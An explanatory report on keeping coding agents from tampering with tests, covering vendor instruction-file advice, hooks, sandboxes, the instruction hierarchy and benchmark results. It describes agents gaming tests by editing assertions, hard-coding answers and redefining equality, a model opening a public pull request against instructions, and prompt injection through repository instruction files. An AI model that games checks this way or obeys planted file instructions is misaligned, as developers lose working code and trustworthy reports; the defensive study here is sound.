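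Several of OpenAI's general instructions still apply to tampering. The company tells the model to avoid "messy hacks just to get the code to work" and to fix the root cause instead of a symptom. It rules out "success-shaped fallbacks", meaning code that returns a plausible result when an operation has failed. It also asks the model to preserve intended behavior and to add tests when behavior changes. A hard-coded answer is clearly a messy hack, and a weakened assertion arguably is too, although the model has to infer this.

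Another rule forbids the agent from reverting changes that the user made. This should stop it from deleting a test that a developer has just written and not yet committed. It is less clear whether the rule stops the agent from changing a number in a test written last year.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". For example, Anthropic replaced an instruction to write no comments by default with one to match the surrounding code. It also moved detailed instructions on verification and code review into skills.

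Anthropic quotes no rule from either version about editing tests. It also doesn't specify whether its evaluations would count a tampered test as a failure, so the result may be weak evidence about tampering. Cursor gives even less detail. Robinson says the company tunes its instructions for each model but doesn't quote them. Users of Claude Code and Cursor therefore have no published assurance that the system prompt protects their tests.

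### How to word a rule

The vendors mostly agree on how to write rules in general, and they want instruction files to be short. Anthropic recommends asking of each line, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?", and cutting the line if the answer is no. When Claude keeps breaking a rule, Anthropic first suspects that the file is too long. Robinson adds that a rule should point to an example file instead of copying it, because the copy goes out of date when the code changes.

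They also recommend rules that someone can check. Anthropic suggests targets such as "All tests in test_status.py pass" and advises listing each command with an example of healthy output. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) repeats the advice to list exact build and test commands, so that Claude doesn't have to infer them. Unlike "Respect the tests," the rule "Don't change files in tests/" meets this standard, because anyone can check it against the list of changed files.

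OpenAI and Robinson both recommend starting with the basics and adding a rule only after the agent has repeated a mistake. When Codex makes the same mistake twice, OpenAI suggests asking it for a retrospective and updating AGENTS.md. This keeps the file practical and works well for mistakes that a developer notices, such as the wrong import style.

The advice to wait before adding a rule works less well for test tampering. A weakened assertion makes the test suite pass, so a developer might merge several before noticing one. Anthropic's question about whether removing a line would cause mistakes is just as hard to answer here. If an agent tampers in one session out of fifty, a few sessions without the rule will probably look fine. It seems better to add this rule at the start, at least in a project where a wrong result has serious consequences.

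#### Reasons, emphasis and the case for fewer rules

Anthropic recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can generalize from the explanation. The sentence that calls removing or editing tests "unacceptable" follows this advice, since it mentions the missing or buggy functionality that could result. That reason also gives a model grounds to avoid skipping tests, which the sentence doesn't mention.

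The advice on emphasis is less consistent. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its staff often added "IMPORTANT" or "YOU MUST" to instructions to improve adherence, and it still suggested this in August 2026. But it also warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so a prompt containing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." may make them use the tool too often. It recommends softer wording for these models.

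The warning is about tools, but a ban could cause the same problem. An agent that applies "NEVER touch the tests" too strictly might refuse to update a test after the developer changes the feature it covers. It makes sense to start with plain wording and add emphasis if the agent breaks the rule.

Anthropic also advises developers to tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do. This advice is about formatting answers, where "write in flowing paragraphs" works better than "don't use Markdown". A rule about tests has to prohibit something, since it is meant to rule out a tempting action, but it can also name the alternative.

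In its July 2026 post on context engineering, Anthropic argues that it had been giving Claude too many rules and that newer models often do better using their own judgment. It found conflicting instructions about documentation from the system prompt, skills and user within a single request. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think harder. For CLAUDE.md, Anthropic recommends briefly describing the project and focusing on its "gotchas", the things Claude couldn't work out from the code.

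Even under the newer advice, CLAUDE.md should specify which tests record a contract with a customer, which are rough drafts, and who may approve changes to them, because a model can't tell this from the code. Anthropic's warning against overly strict skills makes an exception for "highly important areas", and its course still included the ban on test edits a month later, although a general ban on tampering might seem unnecessary for a capable model, which should know that weakening a test is dishonest.

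### What the ban leaves open

#### Tests that are wrong

In step four of the workflow, the developer tells the agent to leave the tests alone and to keep going until they all pass. If a test is wrong, the agent can follow both instructions only by making the code wrong too. The sample block for CLAUDE.md has the same problem, since it requires "all green" and forbids fixing the test. A developer who adds these instructions to keep the agent from tampering with the tests could end up encouraging it to tamper with the code.

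A sample prompt elsewhere in Anthropic's prompting guide asks Claude to report an infeasible task or an incorrect test to the user "rather than working around them". Instead of editing the test or changing the code just to pass it, an agent with this instruction can stop with a failing test and still have done what the developer asked.

In August 2025, Anthropic's wording was only "please tell me". By October, Anthropic had added "rather than working around them" and a sentence against helper scripts and workarounds. An agent could have followed the earlier version by hard-coding the wrong answer and mentioning it afterward, which the new wording rules out.

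The request still depends on the model's judgment. A model may miss a wrong test, or report a correct one as wrong because it can't make the code pass. The developer has to look at the test in either case, but dismissing a false report takes a few minutes, while an unnoticed edit to the test can put a bug into the product.

Other instructions can discourage an agent from reporting a wrong test. OpenAI's starter prompt tells the model not to end with questions "unless truly blocked". A wrong test should count as being blocked, and OpenAI does allow a run to end with "an explicit blocker plus a targeted question". Automatic loops can also discourage reporting. Robinson includes a script meant to keep an agent working until all tests pass, but the script never runs the tests. It prompts the agent to continue for up to five rounds and stops early only if the agent has written "DONE" in a notes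 file. An agent that has correctly reported a wrong test must therefore declare the work done or be told to continue.

#### Tests that have to change

A deliberate change to the specification makes some tests wrong. If a shop raises its discount from 10% to 15%, the test that expects a price of 180 dollars for a 200-dollar item should now expect 170. An agent that literally follows the instruction "It is unacceptable to remove or edit tests" can't finish this task.

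OpenAI's phrase about "updating tests for the change" covers this case but sets no limit, because an agent could describe almost any edit to a test as an update for its change. The independent blog's rule, which makes an exception for tests the user has "explicitly asked" about, falls in between. That exception is still too narrow, because a user who asks for a new discount will often not mention the tests. A better exception would depend on whether the user asked for different behavior.

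#### Hard-coding

An agent can pass a test without editing the test file by adding a special case for the tested input. Anthropic addresses this in the same sample prompt. Its prompting guide warns that Claude may focus so much on passing the tests that it neglects "more general solutions". The October 2025 version gave this warning about the Claude 4 models, and the current version includes it among the techniques for all current models.

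In its sample prompt, Anthropic asks for a solution that works "for all valid inputs, not just the test cases" and tells Claude not to hard-code values. It also writes that tests exist "to verify correctness, not to define the solution". Cursor's course, by contrast, treats committed tests as locking in the requirements. Code that handles only the tested inputs would meet the requirements if the tests defined them, but it clearly fails if the tests only sample them.

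In Cursor's example, one of the tests for `discountCode()` should check that the code "10OFF" takes 10 dollars off. A function that recognizes only that string would pass this test but fail when the shop issued "20OFF".

Anthropic presents this text as part of a prompt, but nothing in it is specific to one task, so a developer could put a shorter version in an instruction file. Compliance with it is harder to check than compliance with a ban on editing tests. The list of changed files shows whether a test file was edited, but to find a special case in the code, a reviewer has to read the code or run it on new inputs.

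### A rule for a payments repository

Suppose a company's repository calculates the fee on each card payment. The agreed fees are in `docs/fees.md`: 2.9% of the payment plus 30 cents, rounded to the nearest cent, with no fee on payments under one dollar. The team could put the following rule in its root instruction file:

```markdown
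## Tests

The tests in tests/ record the fees we have agreed with customers.
A changed test can hide a wrong charge.

- If a test fails, fix the code in src/. Do not edit, delete or skip the
  test, and do not change fixtures or test settings to make it pass.
- If a test contradicts docs/fees.md, leave both as they are. Report the
  test's name, the value it expects and the line it contradicts.
- If the user asks for a different fee, update docs/fees.md and only the
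  tests that state the old fee. List the old and new values.
- You may add new tests.
- The code must work for every valid payment. Add a special case only if
  docs/fees.md contains it, never just because a test expects it.
- Run `make test` before you finish and paste the output. You may finish
  with a failing test if you have reported why it fails.
```

This is longer than "do not modify the tests", but each line covers a case the others don't. Here is how it applies to four situations.

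**The code is wrong.** A test expects a fee of $3.20 on a $100 payment, but the function leaves out 30 cents of the fee and returns $2.90. The agent fixes the function. It may not change the expected value or add a setting that skips the test.

**The test is wrong.** A test expects a 67-cent fee on a $12.50 payment. The exact fee is 66.25 cents, which rounds to 66, so the test contradicts the document. The agent leaves the test failing and reports the conflict. It shouldn't correct the test itself, because the mistake might be in the document. Perhaps the company agreed to round up without writing it down.

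Suppose the user asks to lower the fee rate from 2.9% to 2.5%. The fee on $100 falls from $3.20 to $2.80, and the agent updates the test that expected $3.20. A test that a refund never exceeds the original payment must stay the same because it is unrelated to the fee. The exception depends on what the user asks for, not on what the document contains, because otherwise an agent could edit the document and then use it to justify changing the test.

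**The agent could hard-code the result** by returning $3.20 whenever the payment is exactly $100, instead of adding the missing 30 cents. This wouldn't violate a ban on editing tests, but it would violate the line about special cases. The free payments under one dollar are also a special case, but the agent is allowed to write that one because the document includes it.

A developer who wants a short instruction file can put the essentials in the prompt for a single bug: "Make the failing fee test pass by changing only `src/`. The code must work for any amount. If the test is wrong, leave it and tell me." This prompt needs no exception for changed fees because the developer knows that the task doesn't involve a fee change.

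If `main` holds the version from before the task, the developer can run `git diff main -- tests/` afterward to see every change to the existing tests. After a bug fix, the output should contain no changes to existing tests, and after a fee change, it should match the list in the agent's summary. The diff won't reveal the hard-coded $3.20, but a test on an amount the agent hasn't seen will. For a $40 payment, the function should return $1.46, but the function with the special case still returns $1.16.

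## What authority instruction files are meant to have

Companies that build coding agents treat a line such as "Do not modify the tests" as guidance in their product documentation, even though it is phrased as an order. In their documents about model behavior, they rank it among the other instructions the model receives, and its rank depends on how it reached the model.

### What the vendors promise

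Anthropic makes the clearest distinction, calling the instructions in CLAUDE.md "advisory" and hooks "deterministic". It recommends hooks for actions that must happen "every time with zero exceptions".

For organizations that manage Claude Code on many machines, Anthropic divides the controls between settings, which the harness applies, and a managed CLAUDE.md, which the model reads:

| Concern | Where to configure it | Force |
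|---|---|---|
| Blocking tools, commands or file paths | Settings: `permissions.deny` | Enforced |
| Sandbox isolation | Settings: `sandbox.enabled` | Enforced |
| Environment variables and API routing | Settings: `env` | Enforced |
| Login method and organization | Settings: `forceLoginMethod`, `forceLoginOrgUUID` | Enforced |
| Code style and quality | Managed CLAUDE.md | Advisory |
| Reminders about data handling and compliance | Managed CLAUDE.md | Advisory |
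| Behavioral instructions | Managed CLAUDE.md | Advisory |

A ban on editing tests could be written as a behavioral instruction or set up as a blocked file path. Employees can't exclude the managed CLAUDE.md, so its text loads in their sessions. Anthropic still classes that text as guidance, including any compliance instructions, which a legal department may not expect.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its *Customization* says that AGENTS.md "shapes behavior" and advises developers to pair it with "infrastructure that enforces those rules", such as linters, type checkers and pre-commit hooks (scripts that Git runs before saving a commit). OpenAI's code review guidance recommends tests and linters for checks that a program can decide, and repository rules for matters of judgment. By that standard, a script should enforce a ban on editing tests, because it can easily detect whether a file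 has changed. Repository rules would cover whether a test contradicts the specification, since deciding that takes judgment.

OpenAI also makes a stronger claim for the text itself, saying its Codex model has been "trained to closely adhere" to AGENTS.md, but it gives no compliance rate. Cursor calls its rules "system-level instructions", which sounds firmer than Anthropic's "context", though Cursor's warning against relying on AI guidance as the only security control suggests they have less authority than that.

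Settings can also fail to restrict an agent. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* describes `config.toml` as Codex's "hard runtime controls" and AGENTS.md as natural-language instructions. It also warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on a computer regardless of how Codex was configured, although according to the documentation developers could restrict this. Developers should try to bypass a restriction before relying on it.

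### Blocking edits to the tests folder

Suppose the team with the faulty price function wants any edit to `tests/test_pricing.py` to fail, whatever the model requests. In Codex, they can register a script that runs before each file edit. Following the format in OpenAI's *Hooks*, the script could be:

```python
import json
import sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)
for line in call["tool_input"]["command"].splitlines():
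    if line.startswith("*** ") and ": tests/" in line:
        print("Files under tests/ are protected.", file=sys.stderr)
        sys.exit(2)
```

Codex passes the proposed edit to the script as a patch, with header lines that name the files to add, update, delete or move. If a header names a file under `tests/`, the script exits with code 2 and Codex denies the edit. An agent therefore can't change the expected price from 180 to 190 with a patch. The script allows a patch to `pricing.py`, including one that hard-codes 180.

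OpenAI calls this kind of hook "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do the same work with another tool. If the team attaches the script only to file edits, it won't run when Codex changes a file with a shell command such as `sed -i`. The team could add a check for shell commands, but Codex doesn't yet intercept all of them, and the check would need to recognize every command that can write to a file.

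A hook can also fail open, meaning that an error lets the edit through. For example, a developer might write a script that returns "ask" so that Codex asks for permission before editing a test. Codex doesn't support that response at that point, so it reports an error and makes the edit anyway.

Codex skips a new or changed hook until the developer has reviewed and trusted it. When a colleague clones the repository, Codex could therefore have the written rule in context but no active hook to enforce it. Organizations can avoid this with managed hooks, which don't need each developer's approval.

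Claude Code offers the same kind of hook and deny rules for file paths. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to write the hook, with a prompt such as "Write a hook that blocks writes to the migrations folder", which a team could adapt for `tests/`. Anthropic says hooks "guarantee the action happens", but they guarantee only that the script runs.

The guide Agentic Software Engineering shows a Cursor hook that runs before shell commands, alongside equivalent hooks for Claude Code and Codex. The example blocks `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. A team could use the same event to check for commands that write to `tests/`. The guide recommends starting a new session after changing a hook, because running sessions don't pick up the change.

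#### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts a program at the operating-system level, so it can block a write no matter which command attempts it. According to OpenAI's *Codex*, the local sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace. OpenAI also uses sandboxes for its own work, and the configuration in its *Running Codex safely* permits only two modes, "read-only" and "workspace-write".

Neither mode blocks only test edits. The tests are inside the workspace, so "workspace-write" lets the agent change them, while "read-only" also prevents it from repairing the price function. The team would need to restrict the `tests/` folder itself. Alternatively, they could let the agent edit any file and restore the original tests before the final run, which undoes a weakened assertion however the agent made it.

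#### Checks at the end of a turn

Claude Code's Stop hook runs when the agent is about to finish. It can run a check and keep the turn from ending until the check passes, but if the hook blocks eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn.

If the check only runs the test suite, the agent can pass it by changing 180 to 190. Such a hook might make tampering more likely, since it repeatedly sends an agent with a failing test back to work. A better check would also run `git diff --exit-code main -- tests/`, which fails if an existing test differs from the version on `main`. It wouldn't catch a new `tests/conftest.py` that skips tests, because `git diff` ignores untracked files.

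The limit of eight prevents an endless loop when the agent can't pass the check, for instance because a test is wrong. A turn can therefore end without the check passing, so the team should rerun the check before merging.

### The instruction hierarchy

When no mechanism blocks an agent from violating a written instruction, the instruction's effect depends on how the model weighs it against everything else in the context window. AI companies train their models to prioritize some sources over others, an ordering known as the instruction hierarchy.

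In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict. Their main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page. A model that ignores a planted instruction to leak a password may still change a test when its own fix keeps failing.

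In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Vaughan (2026) calls the instruction hierarchy "the foundational assumption behind every coding agent's security model". Citing a diagnostic study by Kariyappa and Suh, he reports that reasoning models also sometimes fail to follow it. He concludes that this weakens every other defense, including sandboxes. That seems too strong, because an operating system that blocks writes to `tests/` will block them however the model ranks its instructions.

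#### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out six levels in its October edition:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** further rules from OpenAI, which it can vary between products.
3. **Developer:** instructions from customers who build applications on OpenAI's models.
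4. **User:** instructions from the person using the application.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that the context can override without an explicit instruction.
6. **No authority:** the output of tools, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

The "developer" at the third level is whoever makes an application, so someone who runs Codex on their own code is usually a "user". A copy on CSDN of the December 2025 edition has the same six levels.

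To decide what to follow, the model should first collect every instruction that might be relevant. It should then discard any that conflict with higher-level instructions, that a later message at the same level supersedes, or that it suspects are mistakes.

Codex sends AGENTS.md as a user message before the developer's request, so both have user authority and the request comes later. If AGENTS.md contains "never edit files under tests/", the outcome depends on what the developer asks for:

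| Request | Outcome under the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| "Make the failing test pass." | The rule still applies, because the agent can repair the code without editing the test. |
| "Change the discount tests to expect 15%." | The request supersedes the rule for those tests. |
| "Raise the discount to 15%." | Unclear. Some tests now expect the wrong price, but the developer hasn't mentioned them. |

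In unclear cases, the Model Spec advises assuming that earlier context still applies, if plausible. An agent could therefore change the function, leave the old tests failing and report the failures. But the Spec asks models to respect the spirit of instructions as well as their wording, so the agent could also reason that the rule's author never meant the rule to cover a deliberate price change.

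The exception for suspected mistakes creates a similar risk. It lets an agent set aside an obviously outdated rule, but an agent that has failed to repair the function might also wrongly decide that the ban is a mistake.

#### When the same rule has no authority

Instructions in AGENTS.md have user authority if the harness loads the file as a user message. If the model instead opens the file with a tool, the text is tool output, which has no authority by default. This can happen when a Codex session starts in `shop/` and the agent opens `shop/tests/AGENTS.md`, which Codex hasn't loaded.

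A higher-ranked instruction can delegate authority to an instruction file. A change to the Codex prompt, *prompt to read AGENTS.md files (#3122)*, did this by telling the model to obey any AGENTS.md whose folder contains a file the model changes. Under that prompt, an agent that edits `tests/test_pricing.py` must obey `tests/AGENTS.md`, even if the text of `tests/AGENTS.md` arrived as tool output.

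The same change also gives direct instructions from the system, developer or user precedence over AGENTS.md, and gives a file deeper in the folder tree precedence over one above it. Mintlify tells users that their chat prompts "always override instructions in AGENTS.md". That is the intended behavior, but training cannot guarantee that it always happens.

OpenAI's starter prompt for people who build their own harness doesn't include this ranking. Unless the builder adds it, the model has to rely on its training and the order of the messages.

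#### Anthropic's principals

Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document describing how it wants Claude to behave, uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust operators more than users, and whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information rather than commands.

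A CLAUDE.md file doesn't fit neatly into either the user or the operator category. It arrives as a user message, but its standing rules for every session resemble what an operator would write. A developer who writes the file and then types a request acts in both roles. The file may also come from a teammate who isn't in the conversation.

Claude Code has a launch option for adding a rule to the system prompt, which implies that CLAUDE.md ranks below the system prompt. When a typed request contradicts CLAUDE.md, the developer can avoid the question of which one takes priority by naming the exception, as in "Update the discount tests, despite the rule in CLAUDE.md."

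#### An intended ranking

A model can depart from its published ranking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go", usually written for zero to three months ahead. OpenAI says its models fall short because training may lag behind the Spec and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, or training may accidentally teach it something the Spec rules out, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug.

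All of these could affect a rule about tests. For example, a model that learned to obey AGENTS.md on tasks where obeying was easy might break a rule when that is the only quick way to finish.

### Who wrote the file

The "user" label doesn't identify who wrote an instruction. The Model Spec defines the role as both input from users and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The text in AGENTS.md could come from the developer using the agent, a teammate, or a stranger whose repository the developer cloned.

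Cursor can also import rules from any GitHub repository the developer has access to. It scans the repository for rule files, copies them into the project and syncs them. A developer who checked one useful rule might therefore import several others they haven't read.

#### The case for obeying it

The developer chose to run the agent in the repository, and the harness loads the repository's instruction file because it exists to instruct agents. In a team project, other people have usually reviewed the file along with the rest of the code. If the model treated the whole file as untrusted, developers would have to repeat every rule in every prompt, which the file was meant to prevent.

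There is also a good reason to follow an instruction file written by a stranger. Someone contributing a fix to an open-source project needs to meet the maintainers' standards. If the maintainers don't accept edits to existing tests and the agent makes one anyway, they will reject the contribution.

#### The case for treating it as data

Anyone who can change the file can write instructions to the agent, which may be able to reach everything the developer's account can. An attacker could add an instruction to run a script or upload a password.

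Backslash Security describes this as indirect prompt injection through a configuration file that the agent trusts implicitly. It recommends auditing instruction files "like a Makefile" (a file of build commands) and never running Codex unattended on a repository you didn't write. Backslash has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the advice makes sense for any agent that can run commands without approval.

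Codex and Claude Code put stricter controls on hooks than on written instructions. Codex won't run an unmanaged hook until the developer trusts it, and Claude Code requires the developer to accept a trust dialog for the folder. The difference is partly justified, because a malicious hook always runs, while a malicious instruction works only if the model follows it. But an agent that has shell access and follows the instruction can run the same command as the hook.

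#### Rules that restrict and rules that permit

The two approaches mostly lead to the same result for a ban on test edits. Even as pure information, the ban indicates that the project's maintainers don't want their tests changed. The developer probably wants a change that the maintainers would accept, so the model has reason to leave the tests alone.

The approaches differ more when the file contains an instruction the developer may not want followed. If AGENTS.md contains "upload the test results to this address", a model that treats the file as an order might send private information to a stranger, while one that treats it as data would ask the developer first.

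A reasonable policy would be for the agent to follow a repository's restrictions and conventions by default, but ask the developer before acting on an instruction that affects anything outside the project or expands what the agent is allowed to do. This wouldn't stop every attack, since a malicious author could write "never modify `auth.py`" to protect a back door in that file. But if the agent follows that rule and reports it, the developer has a chance to catch the problem, which they wouldn't have if the agent had already sent data outside the project.

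A model can also follow text in a task's files over the user's instructions when it shouldn't. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* discusses an incident in which a model was told not to post externally, but followed a benchmark's own instructions and opened a public pull request on GitHub.

### Why a model can read the rule and still break it

The agent may still change 180 to 190 even if the rule has loaded, the model should give it user authority, and nothing in the developer's request overrides it. At least four causes are plausible, and the evidence for them varies.

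When a test is wrong or the code is too hard to fix, an instruction to make all tests pass conflicts with the ban on editing tests. Anthropic's warning about contradictory rules is relevant but includes no figures. This conflict may account for a large share of test edits, but that is a hypothesis.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which models must write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model of the time reached 68% accuracy. The task differs greatly from a coding session, though, because every instruction was a simple request to include a word, and a 200-line CLAUDE.md contains far fewer than 500 instructions.

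Anthropic reports a similar effect in Claude, which it says ignores half of an overlong CLAUDE.md. "Half" is presumably a figure of speech, since Anthropic gives no measurement. That a single ban on editing tests gets lost this way is still a hypothesis.

The model reads CLAUDE.md near the start of a session, and debugging can then put tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of words) of code and test output between those instructions and the current work. Anthropic says performance degrades as the context window fills and that Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. This account has some credibility because it is a vendor's unflattering description of its own product, but it doesn't show how quickly compliance with a particular rule declines.

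Instructions can lose their effect because the file contains too many rules, even at the start of a session, or because the session has grown long, even if the file contains only one rule. Anthropic recommends deleting lines from a crowded file and clearing the context in a crowded session. If a developer has corrected Claude more than twice on the same issue, Anthropic advises starting a new session with a better prompt, because the context is now full of failed attempts.

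A model rewarded in training for passing tests by any available method may keep using those methods even when a written rule forbids them. OpenAI has admitted that training can teach unintended behavior, which makes this plausible in general. It is still only a hypothesis about any particular test edit, because a model that had never learned to tamper could also edit a test it thought was wrong.

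A developer could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Proposed cause | A change that should reduce test edits if it is right |
|---|---|
| Conflict with the task | Let the agent finish with a failing test if it explains why |
| Too many instructions | Delete the other rules and keep the ban |
| Distance | Repeat the ban just before the agent starts editing |
| Learned tendency | Use a model trained with better protection against tampering, with the same prompt and files |

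The first three changes are easy enough to try in an ordinary project, provided the developer runs the same task many times, because results can vary from run to run. The effect of the fourth is harder to interpret because two models usually differ in many ways besides how their trainers protected the tests.

The causes are hard to separate in ordinary use because they tend to occur together. When a repair is difficult, the agent makes more attempts, and each one adds code and error messages to the context. After many attempts, the rule against editing the test is far back in the conversation, the task seems impossible without breaking that rule, and any tendency to take shortcuts has had more chances to show.

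## Experiments in which models are told not to cheat on tests

Several teams have tested bans on test tampering by giving a model the same tasks with and without the ban, or by using a similar design, and counting how often it tampered. Firmer wording usually reduced cheating, but the effect ranged from almost no reduction to nearly eliminating it, depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. The instruction "do not modify the tests" worked poorly on its own.

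### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents cheat by altering tests so that no correct program can pass them. A passing test suite normally can't distinguish an honest solution from a cheat, but with these tests any pass counts as cheating. An agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

They started from two established sets of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench contains algorithm puzzles, each with one function to write. SWE-bench contains real issues from open-source projects, and an agent may have to work through many files to fix one. Zhong and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests in two ways:

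- A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value with a wrong one. In the shop example, the test might now expect `discounted_price(200, 10)` to return 181.
- A "conflicting" change keeps the original check and adds another that expects a different result from the same input. The shop's test would expect 180 on one line and 181 on another.

The researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests on both the known correct fix and the untouched code, and dropped any task where either one passed the tests. That left 349 tasks in each version. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench, so they did not check its 103 tasks this way. By default, agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed. The eight models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, all date from 2025 or earlier.

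The cheating rate measures disobedience imperfectly. It misses an agent that edits a test and still fails, and it includes edits that a developer might welcome. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given an altered test from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The test required a copied object to hold a different class from the original, although Python keeps only one copy of a class. The model reversed the assertion and explained why in a comment. This broke an explicit order to leave the tests alone, but it probably restored the test to what it was before the researchers altered it. A developer would still want to know about such an edit, but it does far less damage than code that returns wrong answers.

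### The same ban in four prompts

For the LiveCodeBench puzzles, Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts. Every one of them ends with "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" in capitals, so the comparison is about the text around the ban:

- Prompt A, the loosest, asks the model to follow the specification and pass all tests.
- Prompt B drops the request to pass all tests.
- Prompt C asks the model to point out flawed tests, and ranks a correct implementation above passing them.
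- Prompt D, the strictest, tells a model that finds a flawed test to "STOP, identify them and explain why they are incorrect". It adds: "Do NOT try to carve out the code to pass the tests."

On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time under prompts A and B. Under prompt D, o3 cheated on 33% of them and GPT-5 on 1%. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to how many unaltered puzzles the models solved, so the strict wording seems to do little harm to their performance on those puzzles.

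The models had no tools in this experiment. Each received the function and its tests in a message and sent back code to replace the function. Because a model couldn't edit the test file, it could hardly cheat except in the code it submitted, which the ban doesn't mention. GPT-5 could therefore obey "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" literally and still cheat on nearly every puzzle. Prompt D also covers the submitted code and gives the model something else to do. D differs from B in several ways, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any one change.

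For the SWE-bench agents, which did have tools for editing files, Zhong and colleagues put an adapted version of prompt D in the system prompt. It stated the ban twice in capitals. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on the one-off tasks. A looser prompt, similar to B, raised the rates on the conflicting tasks to 66% for GPT-5 and 55% for Claude Opus 4.1.

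Assuming the runs are independent samples, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about seven percentage points between two such rates on 349 tasks. GPT-5's 12-point drop under the stricter prompt is therefore probably real, but Claude Opus 4.1's 5-point drop may be due to chance.

Wording that nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on puzzles did little on SWE-bench, and the prompt may be part of the reason. It told the agent to stop at a flawed test, but it also advised it to "analyze the feedback and iterate" when tests fail, and to use up to ten submissions. A flawed test is also harder to recognize in a large project. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that contradicted the task and justified it as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

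### Kinds of cheating that the ban doesn't cover

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheats by method. Some agents edited the tests, the only method a literal ban covers. Others hard-coded answers, changed what the program counts as "equal" so a comparison always succeeds, or made the code track earlier calls so the same input could give different results.

The mix of cheating methods differed by company. On the conflicting tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of cases. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly hard-coded the answer, and the Claude models again mostly edited the tests.

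Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks. If 79% of those cheats were test edits, it edited the tests in around 40% of those tasks, even though its system prompt banned this twice. This estimate is rough because the 79% also covers runs with a simpler harness. A developer who checks only whether the test files have changed would miss much of GPT-5's cheating.

Automatic review catches only some of the cheating. The researchers asked Claude models to read the transcripts and flag cheating, and the models caught 86–89% of the cheats on the puzzles but 42–65% of those on SWE-bench.

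Allowing models several submissions instead of one also increased cheating. Averaged over all the models, the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%, while the share of genuine SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 80% to 83%. An instruction to keep going until the tests pass probably increases cheating too.

The easier the original task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. This seems to contradict the idea that agents turn to tampering when an honest repair is too hard. But only successful cheats were counted, and on a hard task an agent may need to understand much of the code even to cheat. The result may reflect how hard it is to cheat successfully more than how willing the agents are to try.

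### Locked tests, hidden tests and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also compared the written ban with limits on access. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, and most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code meant to handle unexpected tests. But agents that couldn't see the tests solved fewer of the genuine tasks.

Making the tests read-only stopped agents from gaining anything by editing them, without reducing the agents' honest performance. The researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so a lower cheating rate doesn't mean that the models were less inclined to edit them. The protection worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't prevent hard-coding or the other ways of cheating.

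The option to stop had the largest effect on OpenAI's models. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to submit a fixed phrase if they found an error in the task. The phrase flagged the task for human intervention and immediately ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the genuine tasks fell slightly.

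The strict prompt had already contained the word "STOP". In the standard setup, however, the harness required a fixed number of turns and returned more feedback after each failed submission, so an agent that stopped and reported the flawed test would have received another list of failures and another turn. The flag gave the agent a way to follow the instruction to stop. A Stop hook that keeps sending the agent back to work can contradict such an instruction in the same way.

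Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a similar split between companies. They tested an instruction to give up on impossible tasks in two coding settings and one data-entry setting. It strongly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, while other companies' models cheated about as much as before or slightly more. They developed their coding test independently of *ImpossibleBench*, which makes the agreement more convincing. The instruction worked better for data entry than for coding. In data entry, cheating fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. The instruction is worth giving to any agent, but a developer who uses Claude shouldn't expect it to replace protecting the tests.

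### Prompts with and without an anti-cheating instruction

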